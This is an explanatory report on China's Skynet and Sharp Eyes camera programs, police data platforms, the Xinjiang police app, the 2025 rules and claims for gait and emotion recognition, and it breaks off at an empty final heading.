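# China's national surveillance programs: Skynet, Sharp Eyes and the social credit system

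## What are Skynet and Sharp Eyes, and how much do their cameras cover?

Skynet and Sharp Eyes are national programs under which Chinese authorities have put video cameras in public places and connected them to the police. Skynet began in 2005 and covers cities. Sharp Eyes began in 2015 and aimed to extend cameras to the countryside and link the networks that local governments had already built. Both are part of a longer series of campaigns, and local governments have often bought equipment under more than one of them.

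Foreign accounts tend to conflate the cameras with police data platforms and the social credit system. Police data platforms are software that combines records from several sources so that police can search for people, profile them and receive alerts about them. *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (Mozur and Krolik, 2019) describes Chinese authorities combining phone scanners, facial recognition cameras and databases of faces and fingerprints in this way. The social credit system is a separate set of records, blacklists and rewards, aimed mostly at businesses.

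The vocabulary of police surveillance makes it easy to confuse with the social credit system. ChinaFile, an online magazine of the Asia Society in New York, found in a 2020 study of government purchasing that two counties in Gansu province had drawn up plans for a camera system that would give every person it captured a daily point score, based on such things as entering an area for the first time. Such a score is a police estimate of risk and is not part of the social credit system. Police buyers also write "blacklist" when they mean a watchlist, a list of faces or identities that sets off an alert when a camera finds a match.

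### Who runs the cameras

No single office runs Skynet and Sharp Eyes. The Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry, usually leads the big campaigns. It answers to the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body that also supervises prosecutors and courts. Local Party commissions likewise supervise the local police, called public security bureaus. The equipment is mostly bought locally. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* sorts some 22,000 contract awards by the name of the purchaser. Police offices made up about 65 percent of buyers, general government offices about 16 percent, and urban management bureaus, whose unarmed officers keep order on the streets, 6 percent. Roughly one buyer in ten was a Party office, so the Party owns some of the equipment itself in addition to supervising the police.

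Before facial recognition arrived, local officials watched neighborhoods through grid management. This system divides a locality into small units and assigns each one a worker, who monitors residents and facilities and reports anything notable to higher officials. A former mayor of Guangzhou said in 2016 that a worker responsible for 200 families could roughly remember who lived in the grid after a month, and could count every member of every family after six months.

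Officials applied this way of thinking to the cameras, especially its focus on outsiders. In dozens of the purchasing documents that ChinaFile read, they asked for systems that can detect a car entering a town or county for the first time. In one district of Jinan, they wanted the system to text the police a warning when that happened.

### From Safe Cities to Sharp Eyes

The nationwide build-up of cameras started in 2003 with Safe Cities, an urban police ministry campaign that covered traffic management and disaster warnings as well as crime. Skynet followed in 2005. It was meant to provide round-the-clock coverage of main streets, schools and business centers in cities, and part-time coverage of minor streets. ChinaFile puts it at 20 million cameras across 16 provinces and cities. Its Chinese name, Tianwang, means roughly "heaven's net", and the resemblance to the name in the *Terminator*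 films is probably accidental. A third urban campaign, Smart Cities, added networked sensors in 2012.

The rural model came from Pingyi, a county of about a million people in Shandong province with only about 300 police officers. Its government began installing cameras in 2013 and had more than 28,500 by 2016, with at least six in even the smallest villages, according to state media reports collected by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Pingyi was unusual in having residents watch the footage, which made up for the shortage of officers. Residents could watch live on their phones or through boxes for their home televisions, which had a button to call the police if something looked wrong. One resident told state media about reporting a collapsed manhole cover, and another had reported a suspected pyramid-selling scheme.

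Sharp Eyes grew out of a policy that nine Party and state bodies issued in 2015 to expand video surveillance nationwide and connect it. The name comes from the slogan "the people have sharp eyes," which, according to China Digital Times' *Sharper Eyes*, the Party used heavily during the Cultural Revolution, when it encouraged citizens to inform on neighbors and relatives. The policy's stated reasons included "social management" and national security as well as crime. ChinaFile found that Skynet and Sharp Eyes involved mostly the same kinds of purchases.

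The 2015 Sharp Eyes policy called for cameras to cover 100 percent of "key public spaces" by the end of 2020. It also called for 100 percent of the video surveillance in key public areas to be on a shared network. CSET found no public report that China had reached full coverage, but the available reports suggested to its analysts that the country had come very close.

Localities set their own definitions of full coverage, so claims of being close to it are hard to interpret. Officials in Shishan, a town in Guangdong, defined it as 100 cameras per square kilometer, or more than 33,000 for the town, and were looking to buy enough to reach 30 percent. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* compares this with Chicago, a heavily surveilled American city, which had about 50 government cameras per square kilometer in 2018, or half of Shishan's standard. A county with a looser definition could announce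 100 percent coverage with far fewer cameras, so the announcement would be weak evidence of how many streets a camera can see.

### How a face search works

Software identifies people in camera images by finding each face and converting it into a template, a string of numbers that represents its features. It then compares that template with the stored templates of known people, called the gallery, and gives each comparison a similarity score. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) explains in its testing of police systems that the operator chooses how many of the top-scoring candidates to see and sets a threshold, the minimum score a candidate needs to be returned.

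Raising the match threshold gives the police fewer false alarms but makes the software miss more wanted people. Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example in which the best three candidates score 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626. The software returns one name if the threshold is 3.0, but with no threshold a human examiner might look through eight.

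The software can miss a person who is in the gallery, or it can match a stranger to someone in it. Misses have become rare under good conditions. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the best algorithms find the right entry among 12 million identities in 99.9 percent of searches, in under a second, if the photo is clear enough.

That figure describes searches for people who are in the database. Most people who walk past a police camera are on no watchlist, so the correct result for them is no match. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) traces false arrests to searches in which the person in the image was not in the database and police acted on the top-ranked candidate, who was someone else.

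### One second, 99.8 percent

In early 2018, Chinese state media published figures for Skynet that are still repeated. Its lead developer, Yuan Peijiang, said the system could scan the entire population in one second with an accuracy of "up to 99.8%," according to Asia Times, which cites the state news agency Xinhua.

According to the *People's Daily* version, reproduced in the blog post *China Deploys "SkyNet" Facial Recognition, Can Compare 3 Billion Faces Per Second* (2018), the system compares faces with a database of criminal suspects at large, making 3 billion comparisons a second. The whole-population claim seems to have been calculated from that speed, at which 1.4 billion comparisons would take about half a second. It describes processing speed and does not establish that Skynet had everyone's face on file or searched for everyone.

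The reports also did not define accuracy, and without a definition the percentage means very little. Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate of Skynet's real error rate, that 99.8 percent meant that 0.2 percent of comparisons gave a wrong match. Searching one face against 1.4 billion others would then return about 2.8 million wrong candidates. Even checking a passer-by against a watchlist of 10,000 fugitives would produce about 20 wrong names. No police force could work with such a system, so the developer probably meant something else, perhaps the share of searches that put the right person first, or the result of a test that compared pairs of photos. Dahlia Peterson, a research analyst at CSET, wrote that such claims "ignore glaring technical limitations."

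The police ministry's own accuracy targets were much lower. In 2015 it started a project to match any face to one of the country's 1.3 billion identity photos within three seconds. Chen's *China to build giant facial recognition database to identify any citizen* reported a goal of about 90 percent accuracy. Biometric Update's *China developing huge facial recognition database to identify citizens* gives the requirement as above 88 percent and quotes a ministry researcher, Fan Ying, on the "unprecedented challenges" the team had met. Algorithms have improved a lot since, but a database of the whole population is more than a hundred times the size of the 12 million in the National Academies' figure, and street cameras rarely get a posed, well-lit face.

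The arrest figures from the same period are also questionable. Fortune's *In China, facial recognition tech is watching you* (2018) cites a *Workers' Daily* report that Skynet's cameras had helped catch some 2,000 suspects since 2016. The Xinhua account reports that more than 2,000 fugitives were caught in a single year in one unnamed province. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and neither is enough to judge how well the searches worked without a count of false alerts.

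### What local governments bought

Better evidence comes from procurement notices, in which Chinese government offices list what they want to buy or have bought. ChinaFile collected 76,375 of these notices, posted between June 2004 and May 2020. Each contained a surveillance keyword and came from a body with a role in monitoring the public, such as a police bureau or a Party commission. About 22,000 of them recorded contracts that had been awarded.

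More than 8,500 state and Party agencies were buyers in those awards. In 2019, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the national total, bought surveillance equipment. Contracts from 2016 to 2020 that mentioned Sharp Eyes totaled more than 14 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion). Facial recognition spread late but quickly. The phrase "human face" occurs in one award from 2009, about 350 from 2018 and 470 from 2019.

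These records show intent, since an office may buy a camera and never install it, or install it and never connect it. The dataset also has gaps that are not random. It contains only 176 notices from Xinjiang, where surveillance was growing fastest, and ChinaFile suspects that officials deleted others after news coverage. The larger set of 76,000 can also overcount purchases, because it may list the same one as an announcement, an amendment and an award. The 22,000 awards are therefore the safer basis for counting.

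The documents show that Xiqiao, a town of roughly 300,000 people in the city of Foshan, planned in 2019 to buy 300 cameras compatible with facial recognition, on top of more than 1,100 ordinary ones commissioned since 2006. The planners started from a list of human needs: food, clothing, housing, transportation, health care, finance, education, entertainment and leisure travel. They chose camera sites at the entrances to places where people meet those needs, including grocery stores, kindergartens, movie theaters and a martial arts gym. They then graded sites by how easily a camera could capture a clear image of a face. Security checkpoints, where people line up one at a time, ranked as "core" points, while sidewalks and scenic areas were "auxiliary." A tourist climbing the local mountain would pass about ten places where a camera could capture her face, the last of them beside a statue of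 the goddess Guanyin.

Chongxin county, in Gansu, sought nearly 400 cameras the same year but listed only five as compatible with facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple that draws tourists. The low count is partly a matter of labeling, since software can search the images from any camera with high enough resolution. Still, the county planned to put the expensive equipment in only those two places.

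ChinaFile concluded that China's surveillance system remained "an unfinished patchwork." No single database held all the country's surveillance data, and even an advanced local system might lose track of someone who crossed the county line. Local ambitions varied just as much, and one Harbin district wanted software to predict who would turn violent. Samantha Hoffman, then an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ChinaFile that this picture could be misleading. She saw "a bit of chaos" but also "a lot of standardization," and said that projects that run for decades can be effective without working perfectly from the first day. She pointed to industry alliances that were already setting common technical standards.

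The purchasing records partly support her claim. The number of notices about sharing video between systems rose every year through 2019, when Beijing was seeking a platform to join about 200,000 cameras from different departments, with room for a million. Several provinces wanted software to pull in private feeds from hotels, gas stations and shops. AP's more recent *From beaches to ski slopes, photos show how cameras keep watch* goes much further, describing linked systems that let authorities "track and control virtually anyone in the country." The purchasing records aren't enough to establish that, because they stop in May 2020 and show that officials were trying to close the gaps, but not how many they closed.

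### Counting the cameras

Published estimates of the number of surveillance cameras in China range from under 200 million to 700 million, and much of the difference comes from what people count and when. The lowest estimate, which has the clearest origin, is from the research firm IHS Markit. It estimated that China had about 172 million surveillance cameras in 2016 and the United States had 62 million, as reported in The Washington Post's *In China, facial recognition is sharp end of big data drive* (2018). By those figures, the United States had more cameras per person.

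CSET's figure of more than 200 million explicitly includes both public and private cameras. Totals above 600 million seem to rest on a forecast. In *Sieren's China*, a column for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Sieren wrote that China had 176 million cameras and would have 450 million more by 2020, which would total 626 million. The figure of 700 million that also circulates, or one camera for every two people, does not appear to be based on a published count.

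These national totals include private cameras, such as those in shops, whose footage the police may never see or may see only after a robbery. ChinaFile's figure of 20 million for Skynet is a better guide to the state's own network in the cities, though it leaves out Sharp Eyes and any cameras that local governments bought under other names.

### The 2025 rules

For most of this period, China had no national regulation devoted to public cameras. The police ministry drafted one in 2016, as Sixth Tone reported at the time, but it did not take effect until April 1, 2025. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it as the *公共安全视频图像信息系统管理条例* (2025), or Regulation on the Management of Public Security Video Image Information Systems.

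Under the regulation, local governments build the systems on main roads, bridges and squares and pay for them from their budgets. Whoever operates a mall, school, hospital, station or train builds the system there. Nobody else may install cameras in those places, and the regulation bans them entirely in hotel rooms, dormitory rooms, bathrooms and changing rooms. Whoever runs a camera system must post visible signs and log who retrieves footage and why. They must keep recordings for at least 30 days and then delete those that have served their purpose, unless another law sets a different period. Fines are small, at most 20,000 yuan (under $3,000) for an organization that installs cameras where it should not.

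Operators must also register each system with the county police within 30 days of switching it on, reporting its location, the number and type of cameras, and how long it stores footage. Operators of older systems had 90 days to comply. The Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's *北京市公安局关于开展公共安全视频图像信息系统备案工作的公告*, a notice to operators in the capital, directed them to register on an online platform run by the police ministry by July 1, 2025. The ministry should therefore now have something close to a real inventory of cameras in the main public places, but the regulation doesn't require it to publish a total.

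The regulation sets only loose limits on the police. State bodies may view and retrieve footage to enforce the law or handle emergencies, but only as far as the task requires and within the powers and procedures set by other laws. The regulation itself does not require a warrant or outside approval. The police inspect everyone else's systems, while complaints about police misuse go to their superiors or another competent department.

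China has had separate rules for facial recognition since June 1, 2025. The *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued jointly by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the police ministry, constrain places such as gyms and apartment blocks. They generally bar a business from making a face scan the only way to prove identity when another method would work, and they require anyone who stores the faces of 100,000 people to file with the internet regulator.

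In public spaces, the equipment must be "necessary to maintain public security," a phrase the measures do not define. Police cameras exist for that stated purpose, so the requirement will seldom stop one. People must be told that a system is processing their faces unless another law or regulation says otherwise, and the measures do not apply to research or to training algorithms. The internet regulator enforces the measures together with other authorities, including the police.

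## How do police combine data to track people and predict trouble?

Police data platforms link records from different sources to one person, then check that person against lists and rules. A hotel registration, a train ticket and a camera image each reveal little on their own, but linked to the same person they can show where someone slept, how they got there and who was with them.

China's police ministry launched the Golden Shield Project in about 2000 to connect police databases nationwide. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) traces later data platforms partly to "intelligence-led policing," a British model from the 1990s that the ministry began adopting in 2003. Under that model, police use intelligence to make decisions at every level, from strategy to the work of officers on the street.

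### From a record to an alert

In 2017 the Public Security Bureau of Xiangfang, a district of the northeastern city of Harbin, invited bids for a platform under the Skynet campaign. The bureau divided the job into modules, according to ChinaFile, so its tender is a useful guide to how police expect such software to work.

One module was for "key persons", the official term for people the authorities single out for monitoring, from former prisoners to petitioners. It would draw on their phone information, railway tickets and hotel stays. Another module would use bank card numbers and transactions to reconstruct a person's international financial ties.

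Records like these are easy to match to one person, because hotels, railways and banks register customers by their national ID. Data from cameras and phone scanners is harder to match. A device called a WiFi sniffer picks up identifying codes from nearby phones, but police still have to work out whose phone each one is. They usually do this with software that looks for a face and a phone that repeatedly appear at the same place and time. The more often this happens, the more likely the software rates the match.

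Mozur and Krolik obtained figures for one such system in Zhengzhou. Over four days in April 2019, it logged more than 67,000 phones and about 8,700 different faces. It matched about 3,000 phones to faces, with varying confidence, or about a third of the faces and fewer than one in twenty of the phones. More days of data should produce more matches, but two colleagues who always arrive together would still be hard to tell apart.

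Authorities in Fujian hoped to use the sniffers to learn not only a phone's identity but also its owner's accounts on the messaging services QQ and WeChat and the shopping site Taobao. ChinaFile judged this technically possible on some phones because many Chinese apps used weak encryption or none.

Once police have linked records to the same person, the software can search them for patterns. Xiangfang's movement module would map a person's daily travels so that police could "spot any abnormalities and intervene in advance." Another module would look for links between people, such as a shared hotel, internet cafe or flight. One shared flight is poor evidence of a relationship because it links everyone on board, so a sensible system would have to give weight to repeated coincidences.

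An alert can come from a watchlist or from a rule. Police in Luchuan county, in Guangxi, wanted up to five watchlists with a different alarm for each. In 2019, a Party commission in Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district bought a system that could hold 999 watchlists, each with its own match threshold. That would let officials accept more false alarms for a fugitive than for a petitioner. Rules can flag people who are on no list, for example when a car enters a county for the first time. Some counties planned to add up such signs into a daily risk score.

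The Xiangfang tender shows what the bureau wanted, but it is not clear how much of it the police received or used. The same uncertainty applies to the "Police Cloud," a program to pool police data at the provincial level that Human Rights Watch described in 2017. Maya Wang, a researcher there, told ChinaFile that the group had documented equipment purchases but knew much less about whether the data had been integrated. Even within the police ministry and its branches, there were separate systems for fugitives, migrants, borders and the general population.

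### The Xinjiang police app

The clearest evidence of what happens after an alert comes from Xinjiang, in the far northwest, where the authorities have held Uyghurs and other Muslims in mass detention. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, supplied by a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officers use to communicate with the platform and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it.

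The researchers read the app's source code and used it to recreate many of the screens officers would see. They had no login and did not connect to the police servers, but a person familiar with the app recognized the recreated screens. This method shows what officers had to look for and report, at least in the version from November 2017, but it can't show how the central system worked internally or how many people it flagged.

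Much of what the app treated as suspicious was lawful and ordinary. It flagged people who used a phone registered to someone else, left their registered area without permission or stayed abroad "too long." Officers had to check for 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which let users get around censorship. Donating to a mosque or avoiding the front door could also count against someone. People could even be investigated because a relative had just acquired a new phone number.

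The individual checks were simple. Gas stations in Xinjiang recorded license plates and made drivers swipe their ID cards, so the platform could compare the driver with the car's registered owner. If the two differed, it sent an officer to find out why. If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, the officer received the meter readings and chose an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation or farming. The officer could also choose "no explanation", which marked the person as suspicious. The officer then decided whether the police should investigate further.

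Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform seemed to run on if-then rules and might be less sophisticated than officials advertised. For flagged people identified at checkpoints, the code listed three possible instructions: collect information, hold for interrogation or arrest immediately.

Interviews with former residents link particular alerts and phone checks to punishment. A man whom the group calls Alim set off an alarm when he entered a mall, a week after his release from several weeks in detention, and police told him to stay away from public places. Another man told police that WhatsApp had come installed on the phone he bought abroad, and his wife sent the receipt to prove it. The authorities took him to a "political education" camp shortly afterward. These accounts are too few to show what share of detentions began with the platform.

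The app also contained hints that the platform was poorly connected. When someone's ID card stopped appearing in the records, the officer could report that the person had left Xinjiang, was in criminal detention or was in political education. Human Rights Watch reasoned that a platform linked to its counterparts elsewhere would already have a record of someone leaving the region. By the same logic, the platform seems to have lacked reliable access to the state's detention records.

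### What is particular to Xinjiang

In 2017, Shawan, a county of a little more than 200,000 people in northern Xinjiang, planned to add thousands of cameras. According to a feasibility study ChinaFile examined, the county had 484 cameras and needed 4,791, or roughly one for every 42 residents. Seventy of the new cameras would have facial recognition, and 50 of those would go in mosques. Nearly two-thirds of the county's residents were Han, China's majority ethnic group.

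The study's list of people to track included drug users, gamblers and the long-term unemployed, as well as those with "a history of terrorism." Planners also wanted to train a tracking system on the photos and ID numbers that people had to provide at hotels and internet cafes.

Most of this equipment was common across China. Shawan was responding to the same 2015 central policy as everywhere else, and police in Beijing, Guangdong and several other places were also seeking WiFi sniffers. Ethnic targeting also occurred outside Xinjiang. Authorities in Guangxi and Beijing issued notices seeking software that could tell whether a person was Uyghur, and one county in Fujian wanted to monitor places where Uyghurs lived.

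The authorities in Xinjiang targeted more people than those elsewhere in China and confronted them more often. Police there treated whole ethnic and religious groups as suspect, while police elsewhere concentrated on suspects, outsiders and potential protesters. Xinjiang also had checkpoints throughout the region and small street-corner police stations, which otherwise existed only in Tibet, so officers could quickly stop someone after an alert.

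### The exposed Zhangjiakou dashboard

In January 2026, Marc Hofer, a German cybersecurity journalist who blogs as NetAskari, found an unsecured website called the "Dynamic Control Platform for Overseas Personnel," which he described in *Sharp Eyes*. It appeared to have been built for police in Zhangjiakou, a ski destination near Beijing that co-hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics. The site held close to 12,000 entries, including records on over 300 foreign journalists and more than 700 foreigners living in the city, according to NDTV's *How China's Surveillance Network Follows Foreigners Into Their Homes*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation.

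At least some of the personal data was real, since Hofer found his own photo, passport number and an old mobile number. The journalists' files covered people based in Beijing around 2021, and the photos looked like those officials take for visa renewals. The site also held train records down to the carriage and seat, and a list of visitors to a nearby ski resort with their names, photos and passport details. Zheng (2026), in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, reports that the system had mapped the movements of Hofer's acquaintances who had recently skied there.

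The software around this data was unfinished. Every person whose file NetAskari checked had the same "risk level" of 63 percent, evidently a placeholder. The report generator produced stray formatting code, other pages contained dummy text, and the system was receiving no live data. The login page already had a username and password filled in. In The Sydney Morning Herald's *The mysterious database that provides clues to China's foreign surveillance*, Hofer calls the system "just a demo of a test system."

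However, NDTV notes that the site's record of recent logins listed several police stations in Zhangjiakou and elsewhere. The Times could not establish whether officers were testing the system or using it for real work. By May the site had disappeared.

The dashboard is therefore better evidence of data sharing than of live tracking. Someone had combined visa files from Beijing with a private resort's records in another province, but the journalists' files were about five years old, which suggests a copied list more than a live connection. Zheng's claim that such systems let the authorities "perfectly anticipate" a reporter's itinerary goes too far. The same article mentions a 2025 contract worth $200,000 for a "Holistic Personnel Archive System" in Shanghai's Putuo district, so at least one other police bureau was paying for something similar.

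### The 2026 camera upgrade

Local governments are adding newer AI to their camera networks. *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, Financial Times, 2026) draws on 12 tenders and interviews with people familiar with the contracts. The push began in 2024, when Wang Xiaohong, the minister of public security, told police to upgrade their equipment and move toward predictive policing. A series of violent attacks in public places had shown that the existing cameras were good at following known targets but poor at spotting danger from anyone else.

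The biggest practical change is that operators can now search footage using a written description. Older systems needed an image of the target to find matching video. With the latest products from Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, an operator can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the relevant clips. Because the search is based on appearance, it can find people who are not on a watchlist, though police still have to identify them.

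The new systems also send alerts about behavior such as erratic driving, growing crowds or lingering by a bridge, a possible sign of a suicide attempt. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, budgeted 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) for 175 cameras with software to detect "abnormal" behavior. The tenders don't show how often such alerts are right. Industry executives told Olcott that the upgrade was saving police a lot of time in Hangzhou, where Hikvision is based, but their industry has an obvious interest in saying so.

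So far this is a fairly cheap addition to the old network. The 12 budgets ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. Even if each of China's roughly 3,000 counties and districts spent 10 million, the total would be 30 billion yuan, a tenth of what analysts think the first generation of equipment cost. AI cameras can cost three times as much as older ones, and some local governments are already behind on their bills. Many are keeping their existing cameras and replacing only the local servers that process the video.

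### Can software predict who is dangerous?

Xiangfang's most ambitious module was meant to predict terrorism and violence. Police would train it on old case files, and it would then "classify and make predictions about all people." Such software generally learns which recorded traits distinguish past suspects from everyone else and gives a higher score to anyone who shares them.

Violent attacks are hard to predict because they are so rare. If 100 people in a district of a million were going to commit one, software that correctly flagged 99 percent of them and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of everyone else would flag 99 future attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. The police would have to investigate them all to tell them apart. Real software is unlikely to be nearly that accurate.

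Software trained on police records also reproduces the habits of the police. In a 2016 report cited by ChinaFile, the American Civil Liberties Union said of American software that crime data mostly records what police respond to and encounter, rather than how much crime occurs. If officers stop migrants more often than locals, they will record more offenses by migrants even if both groups offend at the same rate. The software then rates migrants as riskier and sends officers to stop more of them, and the resulting records appear to confirm the rating. In Xinjiang, where officials have treated beards and large families as warning signs, any prediction based on the case files would reflect those prejudices.

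There is little evidence that such tools work in China. In *An Invisible Cage*, Mozur, Xiao and Liu call the new policing technologies "largely unproven" after reviewing procurement documents. In *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk*, Barnes (2026) reports on research showing that a Chinese company struggled to develop its predictive technology while US restrictions were in place. The tools' promoters are more confident. In *China’s security state sells an AI dream*, Wang describes executives and government researchers telling police from across the country, gathered at a Beijing hotel, how AI could perfect surveillance.

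### Effects on protest and arrests

Surveillance can suppress dissent even without prediction if people expect the police to identify them. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure this. It combined data on 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog. It found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area.

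It is harder to establish whether the purchases then reduced protest, because places that buy facial recognition differ from places that don't. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely protests are but is outside officials' control. Weather that makes protests more likely led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere. The economists conclude that the technology suppresses protest, and they also find that AI innovation benefits from the government's demand for it.

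The result is suggestive, but a government that buys facial recognition may also hire more police or censor more news, and either could produce the same pattern. Because the unrest data comes from news reports, censorship could do so without preventing any protests. The contracts also show only what officials bought, not whether they used it.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that rulers who can't tell who opposes them have to keep the whole population content, for instance by spending on public services. Surveillance lets them identify their opponents and spend less on everyone else. To test this, Xu compared how Chinese counties changed after they acquired digital surveillance with how other counties changed over the same period. Xu found that surveillance led to more security spending and more arrests of political activists, but fewer public goods.

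This comparison assumes that the two groups of counties would otherwise have developed in the same way. That may not be true, because *AI-tocracy* finds that unrest drives purchases, and a county facing unrest might have arrested more activists even without new technology. Still, the two studies are consistent, since police who can identify organizers early might well make more political arrests and face fewer protests.

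The effect on everyday behavior may be weaker. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring makes people follow rules at first, but the effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk of breaking the rules.

None of these studies can show that a particular system led to a particular arrest. In February 2020, police detained Xu Zhiyong, a civil rights lawyer who had been in hiding for nearly two months. He had stopped using a cell phone but sometimes went out to eat and exercise. A camera may have recognized him, or police may have found him through an informant or a friend's phone. Maya Wang told ChinaFile that finding definitive proof in such cases is "like trying to find a needle in the sea." The police ministry does not have to disclose its surveillance to the public or to other government agencies. Outside Xinjiang, people seldom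 know how the police found them.

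## Can cameras read emotions or identify people by their walk?

Besides face recognition, Chinese companies sell police software for gait and emotion recognition. Gait recognition identifies people by their body shape and how they walk. It works well in laboratories but less well outside them. Emotion recognition is meant to infer what a person feels from their face, voice, movement or bodily signals. Its scientific basis is much weaker, although vendors often present it as the next step after face and gait recognition.

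### How gait recognition works

The software finds a walking person in each frame of a video and removes the background, leaving a silhouette. It scales the silhouettes to the same height so that distance from the camera matters less. A neural network then converts the sequence into numbers that represent the person's build and how the outline changes from step to step. As in a face search, the software compares those numbers with stored ones and ranks the closest matches.

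The main attraction of gait recognition is that it doesn't require a face. *AI security cameras may soon recognize your walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes a new system as a long-range aid for when faces are blurry, hidden or too small to identify reliably.

The best-known Chinese vendor of gait recognition software is Watrix, which has roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2018 its chief executive told the Associated Press that the software could identify people from up to 50 meters away, even from behind, with 94 percent accuracy. The AP reported that police in Beijing and Shanghai were already using it. At the time the software could not analyze video live, and it took about ten minutes to search an hour of footage. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people the software had to choose from or what they were wearing.

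GaitSet, a program for identifying people by their walk that researchers at Fudan University published in 2019, ranked the right person first in 95 percent of searches on a standard set of indoor recordings. That fell to 87 percent when people carried a bag and 70 percent when they wore a coat, since both change the silhouette. The program also had to tell apart only 50 people in this test. On footage from a large supermarket's cameras, with many more people to choose from, it was right only about 37 percent of the time. Newer programs have at least doubled the supermarket score, but a city's cameras film far more people than a supermarket's, in all kinds of weather and clothing.

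Police also need a recording of someone's walk before they can search for it. China has an identity photo of nearly every adult, but its ID cards do not include a gait sample. Gait recognition is therefore probably most useful for following a person from camera to camera until one captures a usable image of their face.

### Who sells emotion recognition, and to whom

The Chinese vendor Alpha Hawkeye has called emotion recognition "biometrics 3.0" and classed gait analysis as second-generation. The comparison is misleading because police can check whether a gait match identified the right person, but they have no record of what people really felt against which to check an emotion reading.

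The most detailed account of China's emotion recognition market is *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), which Vidushi Marda and Shazeda Ahmed researched for ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organization based in London. They searched two Chinese academic databases, Chinese-language news and a company directory that listed 19 firms as working on emotion recognition. They kept eight of those firms and added 19 that they found in articles, for 27 in total. The companies sold products for use in public security, driving and education.

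Marda and Ahmed found three uses of emotion recognition in public security. "Early warning" systems scan crowds for people who seem suspicious. Other systems help officers watch someone more closely after a first alert. In interrogations, software scores a suspect's face, voice and body for signs of stress.

The early-warning idea assumes that people feel guilty before they commit a crime and can't fully hide it. A researcher at the Hubei Police Academy proposed training software to pick out "dangerous people" with no criminal record, using videos of criminals before and after their crimes. Two researchers at Sichuan Police College wanted to use fleeting facial expressions to find supporters of Tibetan independence at road checkpoints. They argued that this would be fairer to travelers because it would make the checks quicker.

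Alpha Hawkeye sold early-warning systems for stations, airports and borders. Its method relies partly on a supposed link between emotions and tiny head movements. According to a local news story, authorities at the railway station in Yiwu, Zhejiang province, used its system to catch 153 "criminals" between October 2014 and October 2015. The headline of a local report on a two-day trial there was about five people carrying two ID cards. Officers can find a second card by searching a bag or checking a database, and carrying one is little evidence of what a person feels. Like Skynet's arrest figures, the figure of 153 means little without a count of false alerts, or of the offenders that ordinary checks would have caught.

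The company's most public success is no more convincing. According to the state-run Global Times, its product appeared on a state television program in 2018 and picked the one real sniper out of eight soldiers by their expressions, faster than a well-known psychologist. A random guess would have had a one-in-eight chance of being right.

Interrogation software has a different problem, because someone has to decide which answers are right. Miaodong, a startup in Guizhou province, reportedly began with software that was accurate 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance if the task was to tell whether a suspect was lying. The company said accuracy rose to 80 percent after police in the city of Liupanshui shared old interrogation videos. Another company, Xinktech, worked with police officers to label more than 2,000 hours of footage by emotion. Software trained on those labels would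 reproduce the officers' judgments, much as crime-prediction software reproduces the police records it is trained on, and a high accuracy score might only mean that its answers match theirs.

Some sellers also pitch their products to police who see legal requirements as an obstacle. EmoKit, which partnered with police in Qujing, in Yunnan province, noted that changes to criminal law had raised the standards for evidence and argued that under-resourced officers "urgently need new technologies." Because suspects now often stayed silent under questioning, a 2014 paper from the police ministry's university proposed reading their faces instead. ARTICLE 19 argues that using a suspect's involuntary reactions as clues undermines the right not to incriminate oneself.

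### A classroom in Hangzhou

The best-documented trial began in May 2018 at Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, using a system the school had developed with Hikvision, the camera maker. It scanned students' faces every 30 seconds and sorted them into seven emotional states, including anger, fear and neutral. It also recognized six behaviors, such as reading, writing and resting one's head on the desk. Students received a grade of A, B or C. Twenty minutes into each lesson, a screen showed the teacher who was not paying attention, and hallway monitors displayed how many students were making "sour faces."

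The school said it had tested the system on only two tenth-grade classes. One student admitted being afraid to let their mind wander. Others discovered that they could look focused just by staring straight ahead. Some noticed that attentive classmates were getting Cs, and one called the system "very inaccurate." A teacher reported sometimes glancing at the screen but never criticizing a student for appearing on it.

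In spring 2019 the vice principal announced that the school had stopped analyzing facial expressions. The cameras continued to detect heads on desks and issue behavior scores. Detecting the position of a head is much easier than analyzing an expression, but it doesn't show whether the student is bored or ill. To address this, the vice principal proposed using a "white list" of sick students from the school nurse.

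Carmakers also conflate visible signs with inferred emotions. Several Chinese models monitor drivers for frequent yawning and blinking, which are visible signs of tiredness, but their makers group this with emotion recognition. When a Great Wall Motors car registered anger during a reporter's test, it played livelier music. A wrong reading does little harm to a driver, but could do much more to a suspect in an interrogation room.

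### The scientific dispute

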